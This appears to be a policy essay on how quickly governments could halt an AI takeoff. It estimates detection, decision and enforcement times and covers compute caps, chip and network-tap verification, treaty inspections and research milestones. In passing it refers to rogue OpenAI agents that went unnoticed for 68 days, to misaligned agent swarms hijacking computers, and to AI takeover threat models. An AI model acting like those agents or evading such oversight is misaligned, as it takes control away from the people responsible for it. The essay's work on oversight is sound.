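In November, Larsen and Dean proposed limiting capabilities research directly instead of setting minimums for everything else. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the takeoff by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

To enforce the cap, each company would log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and whether its output went into training. The log would also link each experiment to the agent that launched it. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Each company might publish its totals every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them.

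In an emergency, a company that already kept a log like this could find its research jobs within hours. But the auditor would need to see the log continuously, since fortnightly totals could leave a violation unnoticed for two weeks.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives one reason to expect that a cap would slow progress substantially. Time horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, investment in compute also drives better algorithms, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. However, the model assumes that a software-only takeoff can't happen, so it can't show what a cap would do during one.

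Tadepalli's formula for software progress allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes about 66% of compute, counting the customer inference that feeds back into training. Cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the pace of progress if research labour stayed the same. But the AIs doing the research run on the same chips, so their labour could fall too. If it fell in proportion, and humans contributed little, progress would drop to less than a quarter of its former pace.

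Under a percentage cap, a company could double its research by doubling its stock of chips. And as the AI Futures Project noted in August, a constant percentage adds the most time early in a takeoff, when models are weaker, although extra time would be more useful later.

The accounts could also be wrong. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to misclassify research or move it to outside computers. They think more checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company capped at 15% might be using 21%. Under a complete halt, the hidden 6% would be about a tenth of its normal research compute.

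### Which tools exist

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis list 35 capabilities that a halt might need. In 2025 they judged that 15 faced no technical hurdles, 12 needed significant work, and 8 had no working prototype.

| Purpose | No technical hurdles | Significant work needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments; periodic inspections; continuous monitoring of data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their location |
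| Controlling chip production | Watching for new factories; verifiably closing factories | Controls on equipment and materials; factory inspections | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Controlling what chips do | Compute thresholds; controls at data centres | Capability thresholds; deciding which data centres to monitor; inference-only chips | Controls inside chips; software monitoring; monitoring of home computers |
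| Watching developers | Capability reports; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety inspections; in-house auditors | AI auditors |
| Limiting the spread of AI | Restricted access; limits on open release | Security for weights; security for algorithms | Models tied to particular hardware; models that resist retraining |
| Restricting research | Tracking researchers; telling models to refuse AI research | Defining banned research; monitoring researchers' work | None listed |

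The left-hand column lists what governments could do, and they have done only some of it. Two outside organizations, AISI and METR, already evaluate the companies' models, and METR has had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. But Barnett and colleagues were still urging governments to start tracking AI chips internationally, and warned that delay would make this harder.

The entry for data-centre controls in that column looks too generous. Turning chips off is easy, but these controls also include tools for telling from outside what kind of job the chips are running. Versions of those tools that would work between countries that distrust each other were still not ready in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David in Somerville, 2026), a non-expert's survey of the field.

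Controls built into chips are further away. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes chips with tamper-proof limits on calculation and chips that won't run unless their licence is renewed. They concede that parts of the plan, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

An American halt could mostly do without such tools, because the government can send auditors into the companies and punish those that lie. A halt shared with China could not rely on those powers.

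### What inspectors would check abroad

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's draft of a deal led by the United States and China. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to look for existing chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips in those facilities.

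The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore train only small models.

It could still do research, since many of the innovations Barnett catalogued needed only modest hardware. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after two years of unrestricted research, a run at the upper threshold could achieve what previously took nine times as much compute. A single invention can cut the requirement by more than this yearly rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

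Governments would enforce the research ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

These checks depend on people knowing about the research. If AI agents did most of it, a secret project would need few human staff, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research. After that point, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is close or has already passed.

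### Switching chips off or refitting them

The AI Futures Project warned that an unprepared halt by the United States and China might mean switching off most of the chips. Inspectors could check this by measuring electricity use, without learning what the chips had been doing. Companies could switch off most of their chips within days, and inspectors might need several weeks to check the largest sites, though both figures are guesses.

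The alternative is to refit data centres in advance so that they can run models but not train them. This idea appears in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains that countries declare their computing facilities and then pause new training runs, probably by verifying that chips are doing only inference. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that all chips, old and new, would go into data centres that both sides can audit.

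Refitting relies on the fact that chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when answering questions. Chips that train a model together must constantly send each other updates to its weights. To answer a question, they mostly need to receive some text and send some back. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights and a refit limits each rack of chips to sending ten megabytes a second. Sending one full update would then take more than a day, while an ordinary training run makes an update every few seconds or minutes. Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so the limit would slow training by an uncertain amount instead of making it impossible.

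Inspectors could add network taps, which copy the traffic on a data centre's cables. The taps record a digital fingerprint of each message, and the data centre's owner keeps the message itself. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, inspectors later pick random samples and rerun the calculations to see whether the results match. This could let them tell inference from training while checking only a small part of the traffic.

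*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) estimates that taps on a data centre's connections to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the optical cables inside it would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5%. Copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, are harder to tap, and taps for them would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

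| | Unprepared halt | Halt with refitted data centres |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the chips | Most are switched off | They keep running existing models |
| How each side checks | Electricity use, satellites and inspectors | Limits on data transfer, network taps and random samples |
| Work needed beforehand | None | More than a year for some equipment |
| Time to stop training after agreement | Days, then weeks of inspection | Hours to days |

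The times in the last row are guesses, and the figure for refitted data centres assumes that the equipment is already installed and tested. An unprepared halt might therefore stop the chips almost as quickly as a prepared one. Preparation mainly reduces the losses from a halt, because customers could keep using AI, and a government that would lose less might agree sooner.

Nobody has shown that a refit works at full scale. The taps paper called in April for a first demonstration, and the Institute for Progress wants government and industry to build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. The critical essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the plan depends on refitting about 99% of the world's AI compute, even though the AI Futures Project admits that many of the necessary systems don't exist. Each country would also have to trust the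 other's first declaration of how many chips it has, because even a perfect network tap can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that without mechanisms developed now they will "reach for a flawed version". For a halt between rivals, the flawed version would probably be switching the chips off. That might be hard to sustain, since hospitals, businesses and more than a billion users would press for the chips to be switched back on.

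## Comparing the time needed with the time available

A halt arrives in time only if detection, decision and enforcement together take less than the warning time.

The incidents of 2026 give a rough figure for each delay, and the takeoff models give one for the warning time. All of these figures are uncertain, but some of the delays differ so much from the warning time that rough figures are enough to compare them.

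### How long each kind of halt would take

OpenAI needed 68 days to notice what its agents were doing, and heads of state needed another 62 to agree on a joint response. Ending all research without preparation might take five more days, for a total of 135 days, or about four and a half months. The 62-day figure is the least reliable. The heads of state agreed only on a statement, and a binding order might have taken longer, but in June the US government restricted two models within a day.

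To prepare for a halt, companies would monitor every test and log every research job, and Congress would decide in advance who may order one.

| | Unprepared | Prepared | Basis for the prepared figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 68 days | 7 days | Between AISI's three days in July and the 22 days OpenAI needed after its June alert |
| Decision | 62 days | 5 days | Legal authority exists, and officials spend a few days on the evidence |
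| Enforcement | 5 days | 2 days | Companies can find their research jobs in a log |
| Total | 135 days | 14 days | |

Nobody has carried out such a halt, so the two-week figure is a target. Both totals cover only the United States and assume that the companies obey.

### When the warning time ends

The AI Futures Project points out that obvious signs of an AI takeover, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. It suggests two earlier thresholds: a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centres, or the US government can no longer shut down the frontier companies. The warning time ends, at the latest, when such a threshold is crossed. People might not notice the crossing, because a company that never tries to turn off its data centres doesn't find out that it can't.

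To get a number of days, suppose that this point comes after three years' worth of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, before AI did much of the research. Davidson and Houlden expect that much progress to take AI from automating its own research to well beyond the best humans. Suppose also that the first noticeable sign comes two-thirds of the way through, with one year's worth of progress left. The two-thirds is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it.

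### Progress let through

A delay of three months matters more when AI is improving quickly. A second measure takes this into account:

progress let through = activation time × speed-up.

If AI progress is ten times faster than usual and companies take three months to stop, their models would end up 30 months of ordinary progress ahead of the ones that caused the alarm. If the pace rises during the delay, the formula uses the average speed-up over that period.

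This measure also distinguishes between halts that both happen in time. If companies stop after one month's worth of progress, they have models much like the ones they already know, but after eleven months' worth, their models are harder to understand and more useful to a thief.

The comparison has to use the speed-up in overall AI progress rather than in researchers' work. By Cotra's estimate, a researcher at Anthropic could have done 620 days' work in the 62 days that heads of state took to agree on their statement. But overall progress there was only about twice as fast as before, so those 62 days allowed about four months of progress at the earlier pace.

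### Three takeoffs

In the slow case, progress continues at twice the ordinary pace, the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic. Three years' worth of progress then takes 18 months, which is also the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for a takeoff. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the same progress could take anywhere from 12 to 28 months.

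The other two cases come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Its median estimate is that software progress speeds up eightfold, which makes overall progress four times as fast as usual if the stock of chips stays fixed. The top of its range is a 32-fold speed-up, or 16 times the usual pace overall. For simplicity, each case uses a constant pace.

| | Slow | Middling | Very fast |
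|---|---|---|---|
| Pace compared with ordinary progress | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 9 months | 68 days |
| Warning time | 183 days | 91 days | 23 days |
| Unprepared halt, 135 days | 48 days to spare | 44 days late | 112 days late |
| Progress it lets through | 9 months | 18 months | 6 years |
| Prepared halt, 14 days | 169 days to spare | 77 days to spare | 9 days to spare |
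| Progress it lets through | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 7 months |

The very fast takeoff happens to last exactly as long as OpenAI took to notice its agents. An unprepared halt would come long after that takeoff had ended. The six years in the table are only what the takeoff's pace would add up to if it could continue.

Some of these results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the government decided within a day, as it did in June, an unprepared halt would take 74 days and would be in time in the middling case. If the first sign came at the very start of the takeoff, even a halt that took 135 days would be in time in that case. In the very fast case, a prepared halt has only nine days to spare, so if detection took 22 days instead of seven, the halt would be about a week late.

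A government might prefer to wait for a careful study showing that AI research was speeding up, but the study could take most of the time available. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, or 77 of the 91 days in the middling case. The result might also be inconclusive, because METR found that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations. Officials could save weeks by agreeing beforehand on what access they would have and which measurements would be enough to justify a halt.

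### Does readiness pay only when progress is slow?

Preparing a halt may seem worthwhile only if progress is slow and continuous. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. A government that slow might cope with an 18-month takeoff, but preparation that saved it a few weeks would make no difference in a ten-week takeoff. And if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, there might be no earlier sign to react to.

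The AI Futures Project also warns that a government planning to act at a certain milestone may change its mind, or that AI may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree it has reached that one. A faster takeoff makes this more likely.

To test the claim, one can add up the value of readiness over the possible takeoff speeds:

value of readiness = Σ *p* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *v* − *c*

*p* is the probability of a given speed, *q*₁ is the chance that a prepared halt would be in time at that speed, and *q*₀ is the same chance for an unprepared halt. *v* is the benefit of a halt that comes in time, and *c* is the total downside of preparing, including any false alarms.

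The probabilities come from Davidson and Houlden's results for three years' worth of progress. The chances that the halt acts in time are guesses based on the margins in the previous table.

| Takeoff | Probability | Unprepared halt in time | Prepared halt in time | Gain from readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, over a year | 40% | 70% | 90% | 8 points |
| Middling, four months to a year | 20% | 30% | 80% | 10 points |
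| Very fast, under four months | 40% | 0% | 25% | 10 points |
| All | 100% | | | 28 points |

On these guesses, preparation raises the chance of halting a takeoff in time by 28 percentage points. Slow takeoffs account for only eight of those points, fewer than middling takeoffs, which are half as likely. Preparation adds less when progress is slow because an unprepared government also has time to improvise. In a takeoff lasting four or five years, it would add almost nothing.

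If a prepared halt would always fail in a very fast takeoff, that row becomes zero and the total falls to 18 points. More than half of that total still comes from the middling case. For the claim to be true, preparation would also have to be useless in a nine-month takeoff.

A timely halt does not guarantee a good outcome, so raising the chance of one by 28 points would lower the risk of disaster by less than that. The AI Futures Project supposed, for illustration, that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of AI takeover and that good regulation could lower this to about 40%. If a timely halt lowered the risk by the same amount, readiness would lower it by about ten percentage points (28% of 35). If there were only an even chance that a president would be willing to order the halt, the reduction would be about five points. This would still be worth a great deal of money and effort, though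 how much depends on the harm false alarms would do.

The probabilities date from August 2025, and later evidence makes slow takeoffs less likely. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, also gives about a year if a software-only takeoff happens. Moving ten points of probability from the slow case to the middle one raises the total from 28 to 31.

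#### Early stages may be slower than late ones

The three cases assume a constant pace, but a self-reinforcing takeoff would probably start slowly. Suppose the first year's worth of progress happens at twice the ordinary pace, the second at four times and the third at 16 times. These stages would take six months, three months and 23 days, or nearly ten months in all.

People have 23 days if the first sign comes two-thirds of the way through this progress, and 114 days if it comes one-third of the way through. An unprepared halt would be too late in both cases. A prepared halt would be in time in both, but only barely if the sign comes late. A longer takeoff therefore doesn't always give more warning. This one lasts slightly longer than the middling case, but with a late sign the warning is as short as in the very fast case.

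#### A late halt may still prevent the last steps

In the very fast case, a prepared halt lets through seven months' worth of progress but prevents the remaining five. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down matters most late in a takeoff, because the danger is greater then and the AI systems available by then could do more to help with alignment and government. The benefit from the systems' help assumes that people could still trust it. If the systems were already working against their developers, extra time with them might be worth little.

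#### Some preparations help before any alarm

Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the figures. This plan does not depend on anyone noticing a danger first. They expect it to let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down, and to make later regulation faster to write. The figures could also be an early sign of danger if they showed a company rapidly moving chips into research.

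Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such disclosures, even one that does not mention chips. Otherwise a company could use unmonitored chips to break the restriction.

None of these replies deals well with sudden jumps. But a fast takeoff can be smooth enough to give plenty of signs, and slow progress can include a sudden leap in one dangerous skill. The Institute for Progress (IFP) considers a scenario in which jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model happen every week or even every day. Two weekly jumps would happen before a prepared halt took effect. If the jumps were daily, 14 would happen, and stopping in time would probably require a rule that takes effect without waiting for an alarm.

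### Slowing down now or preparing to stop

If people are likely to react too slowly, they can find ways to react faster, slow AI development in advance, or stop it before the danger appears. Amodei, the AI Futures Project and the Institute for Progress each emphasize a different option.

#### Amodei: pace without pausing

Amodei opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be made safe. Many in the industry believe that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, explains that an indefinite pause looks impractical to anyone who accepts this, while pacing might slow development just enough for safeguards to catch up.

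Amodei's own forecast leaves little time for that. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027) a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ordinary agency rule takes 12 to 24 months, so the measures in force by then might be mostly voluntary.

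His main proposal for a speed limit is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland estimated how much this wait and Anthropic's two voluntary steps would delay the takeoff.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | Not given separately | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general |
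| 14-day wait for each model, throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions. The last row is a generous estimate because it assumes the rule starts in January and covers every small improvement. Even so, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months is about as long as an unprepared halt takes. A 14-day wait gives much less time, though Lifland thinks it would be useful as practice. Häggström found the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words. If a takeoff runs through six more generations of Claude, which he considers optimistic, the waits add up to only twelve weeks.

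Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If the claim is wrong, a slower takeoff might only delay the same disaster by a few months.

Amodei is closer to supporting a standby halt than his rejection of a pause suggests. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says governments should be able to block a company's internal training and deployment, not just its releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Using that power on every frontier company at once would amount to a halt. Amodei wants its use to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary decisions. Whether the power was useful in a fast takeoff would depend largely on how quickly that process ran.

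#### The AI Futures Project: stop first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. A pause already in force takes no time to activate, so this plan does not depend on noticing the danger early.

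Its forecasters were less sure in August. All of them wanted aggressive pacing to start by the time AI could replace human software engineers. Some thought starting at once was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good. By November, after METR's study, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and called a pause or substantial pacing "incredibly urgent". They believe that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

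*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) also argues that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment during the takeoff, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic would seek this mainly from the companies and from California. The federal government seems a promising route only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, a federal halt that waits for a warning would need a much more severe incident than any so far, which would leave less warning time.

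An early pause also has drawbacks. Companies would lose research time, and the public would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. If nothing happened, people might decide that the pause had been pointless and refuse another one when it was needed. The AI Futures Project expects instead that early pacing would set a precedent and give institutions practice. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has paused frontier AI before.

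Leicht thinks stopping and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Whether the United States would be in a worse position depends partly on China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow its research without losing its lead, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. That argument supports a cap on research better than it supports a long stop, and it is weaker if a small research lead can grow quickly during a takeoff.

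Companies are unlikely to stop on their own. Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down only with some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell when the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

#### The Institute for Progress: prepare what is useful anyway

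The Institute for Progress is less certain that automated research will cause a dramatic acceleration, so it looks for preparations that would be worth making even without one. Its 23 measures have to target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and bring benefits even if the danger never comes. They also must not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Better defences against hackers and pandemics easily meet these criteria, as does technology for checking what chips are doing.

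Any slowdown would start only when AI research crossed a threshold set in advance. Companies would then move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or to serving customers. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. The institute fears that without such a plan, politicians would respond to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

Some of the institute's evidence is out of date. It noted that as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, and it put the doubling time for software tasks at about seven months. METR has since reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, and that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. Faster progress makes the preparations more valuable but leaves less time to complete them.

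The activation times don't account for when the preparations will be finished, and a halt that isn't ready until 2028 is no use in 2027. A new law could take a year or more, and some of the equipment for monitoring data centres would take at least as long. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, only the quickest preparations would be ready: monitors, research logs, agreed measurements, and auditors already working inside the companies. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei.

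Slowing down now would give more warning of a takeoff and make any later halt more effective. Halving the pace of a takeoff doubles the warning time and halves the progress made during a given delay. In the middling case, the warning would grow from 91 days to 183, enough for even an unprepared halt. In the very fast case, it would grow from 23 days to 46, and a prepared halt would have a month to spare instead of nine days. But companies would have to slow down before anyone had seen the danger, which is the decision many supporters of a standby halt hoped to put off.

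## Halting at research milestones before danger appears

Governments could order a halt when AI reaches a set level of ability at AI research, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The halt would not have to wait for someone to notice rogue agents and work out what they had been doing, which took OpenAI 68 days in 2026.

Somebody would still have to notice that AI had reached the milestone, but evaluators can test for that on a schedule, and governments can choose how early to set the milestone. In a nine-month takeoff, a milestone at the start would give people all nine months to stop the takeoff, compared with 91 days after a sign of danger that appeared two-thirds of the way through.

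### Candidate milestones

| Milestone | How evaluators could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Studies of how much AI speeds up software engineers | Estimates of the speed-up differ widely |
| Share of AI research automated | Company records of staff, experiments and human review | Small errors matter a great deal near 100% |
| Score on a capability index | The same tests for every internal model | A general score may not match research ability |
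| "Precursor" traits | A test for each listed ability | Current models may already have some of them |

No company will fire its software engineers to prove that it has reached the Automated Coder milestone, so forecasters look at uplift, the speed-up that AI gives those engineers. But METR's measurements of uplift differed more than threefold from estimates by Anthropic's staff, so two honest auditors could disagree about how close a company was to the milestone. In August, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave median dates for reaching it that ranged from 2027 to 2030.

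The share of research that AI does is a more relevant measure, and companies already hold much of the evidence for it. IFP wants them to publish how their human research staff is changing, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how often people review each type of task. In METR's simple forecasting model, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

Small errors in measuring how much research is automated matter because, by Amdahl's law, the last few percent account for most of the possible speedup. An auditor who mistook 95% automation for 90% would underestimate the maximum speedup by half.

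A capability index is a single number that evaluators can calculate soon after a company finishes a model. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps focused on AI research and including some private tests that companies can't train for. Auditors would have to test internal models too, since a company could otherwise pass the milestone months before releasing anything. The score could also be used for a narrower rule than a halt, which would let companies sell a model above the limit but not use it for AI research.

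Index scores can rise in jumps, as the record score did with Claude Fable 5.2. A government that wanted to halt before a certain score would therefore have to set the milestone at least one such jump below that score.

Testing every model would be wasteful. LawAI recommends using training compute as an initial filter to decide which models a policy covers, and considers capability evaluations a promising complement. The filter would need regular updates, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

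### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The fourth kind of milestone comes from a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

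The bill would permanently ban such systems and immediately pause work on less capable ones. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

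The bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban would apply to internal deployment as well as released products, so it would cover the models that matter most in a software-only takeoff.

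Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that today's models already have these traits by the sponsors' own account. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that current models could hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. A company could reply that a model automates research only when it does all of it, which Amodei says AI cannot do yet. Judges could accept either reading, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. On Reason's reading, the research trait would be an immediate ban rather than a milestone that triggers a halt later.

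Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. It would need to define the term, which the September bill uses once without explaining.

### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The deal lengthened this interval, called the breakout time, by capping Iran's stock of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges that could enrich more.

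A September 2026 proposal would limit AI in the same way. It would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capability, meaning either fully autonomous recursive self-improvement or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

The proposal uses time to measure how close a model is to danger, because a harmless model can still be too good a starting point for building a dangerous one. Better models speed up research, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. By contrast, having half the uranium a bomb needs does not make centrifuges produce the other half any faster.

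Two to three years includes a large allowance for error. Slow institutions could still react if inspectors believed they had three years and really had one, but they might not if inspectors believed they had one year and really had four months.

The proposal's author thinks AI is only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement at current rates, so today's best models would be above the limit. The author would destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, but everyone would still have access to the best model whose weights are already public.

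Limiting chips could make this less necessary. Breakout time is roughly

distance to danger / violator's pace.

Suppose danger is three years of ordinary progress away. A company that openly broke the rules and kept all its chips might work at four times the ordinary pace and get there in nine months. A hidden group with far fewer chips, working at the ordinary pace, would need three years. The author's one-to-two-year estimate assumes progress at current rates, which few violators could match if inspectors controlled most chips. The case for destroying existing models therefore depends largely on how well governments can find and control chips.

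The authority in charge would also adjust the limit. If someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority could withdraw the most capable permitted model or cut the number of chips anyone may hold.

The weak point is measuring AI's breakout time. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and count its centrifuges, but for AI they can only use models of takeoff, whose estimates range from a few months to many years. Those estimates are still useful for choosing a limit, but two governments that disagreed about them would have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

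### Counting back from danger

The same reasoning can help decide where to put a milestone that starts a halt:

latest safe milestone = arrival of danger − (activation time + safety margin).

Suppose again that AI becomes dangerous after three years' worth of ordinary progress beyond the full automation of AI research. Evaluators test every internal model once a month and need a week to agree on the results, so up to 37 days could pass before anyone knew that AI had reached the milestone. A prepared government then takes five days to decide, and companies take two days to stop. The whole process could therefore take up to 44 days, or 88 with a safety margin of the same length.

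Without preparation, a study like METR's might take 77 days, a decision 62 days and stopping the work five days, for a total of 144 days. Adding a margin of the same length would bring the total to 288 days.

| | Slow | Middling | Very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace compared with ordinary progress | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| From full automation to danger | 18 months | 9 months | 68 days |
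| Latest safe milestone, prepared | 15 months after full automation | 6 months after | 20 days before |
| Latest safe milestone, unprepared | 8 to 9 months after | 2 weeks before | 7 months before |

In every case, a prepared government could let companies continue for about six and a half months longer than an unprepared one before stopping them at a milestone. If danger began after two years' worth of progress instead of three, the milestone in the middle case would have to come three months earlier.

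Nobody would know in advance how fast the takeoff would be. Even a well-prepared government would have to stop shortly before full automation to be safe in a very fast takeoff, and the Automated Coder is a natural stopping point because it comes earlier. If the takeoff then turned out to be slow, the halt would have come more than a year before it was necessary.

An unprepared government may already be too late for the last column. The earliest of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations has the superhuman AI researcher arriving in mid-2027, and seven months before that is late November 2026.

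The five days for a decision assume that officials must act once the milestone is reached. IFP's "if-then" thresholds would not require them to. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to write guidelines that set risk thresholds for automated AI research and the response each should trigger. But neither companies nor the government would commit to the guidelines beforehand, and crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources away from automated research. Officials would not have to invent a plan, but they could still spend weeks arguing about whether to use it.

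Officials would also need to know when a company had reached the milestone. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, "the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. It would not require them to halt. A government could require both, with the report first so that officials had time to check the evidence before a halt was due.

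### Starting early or late

The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin before the Automated Coder milestone. Starting early mostly adds time before that milestone and adds less time to the takeoff afterwards. This is worthwhile if models are already dangerous before they can replace software engineers, but not if most of the danger comes later, because researchers would spend the extra months with weaker models to study and to help them.

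A slowdown now could use up time that the United States would need later in its competition with China, but it could also leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most, if security improved in the meantime. The project estimates that the American lead in capability is about four to eight months. Chinese companies learn from American models, and American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If American companies raced ahead, China might steal a far more capable model than it could steal today.

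The best argument for halting at an early milestone is that people may recognise a milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. If a takeoff ran at four times the ordinary pace, AI would make about ten months' worth of ordinary progress during a 77-day study of whether it had reached a milestone. Companies would have reason to dispute the result, and the argument could take longer than the study. Choosing an earlier milestone allows for this delay, but makes it more likely that companies will stop when there is no danger.

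The project's forecasters all support trying moderate pacing now. A trial would show how long measurement takes, which is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation above.

### Vague wording and deliberate failure

Reason's criticism of the Sanders bill applies to many milestones. A word like "greatly" leaves companies and courts to argue about how much acceleration is too much, and a halt cannot start within days if they must settle that first. A numerical threshold avoids the argument but is easier to evade. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban was similarly specific. It named some guns by model and described others by their features, and manufacturers soon sold versions without those features.

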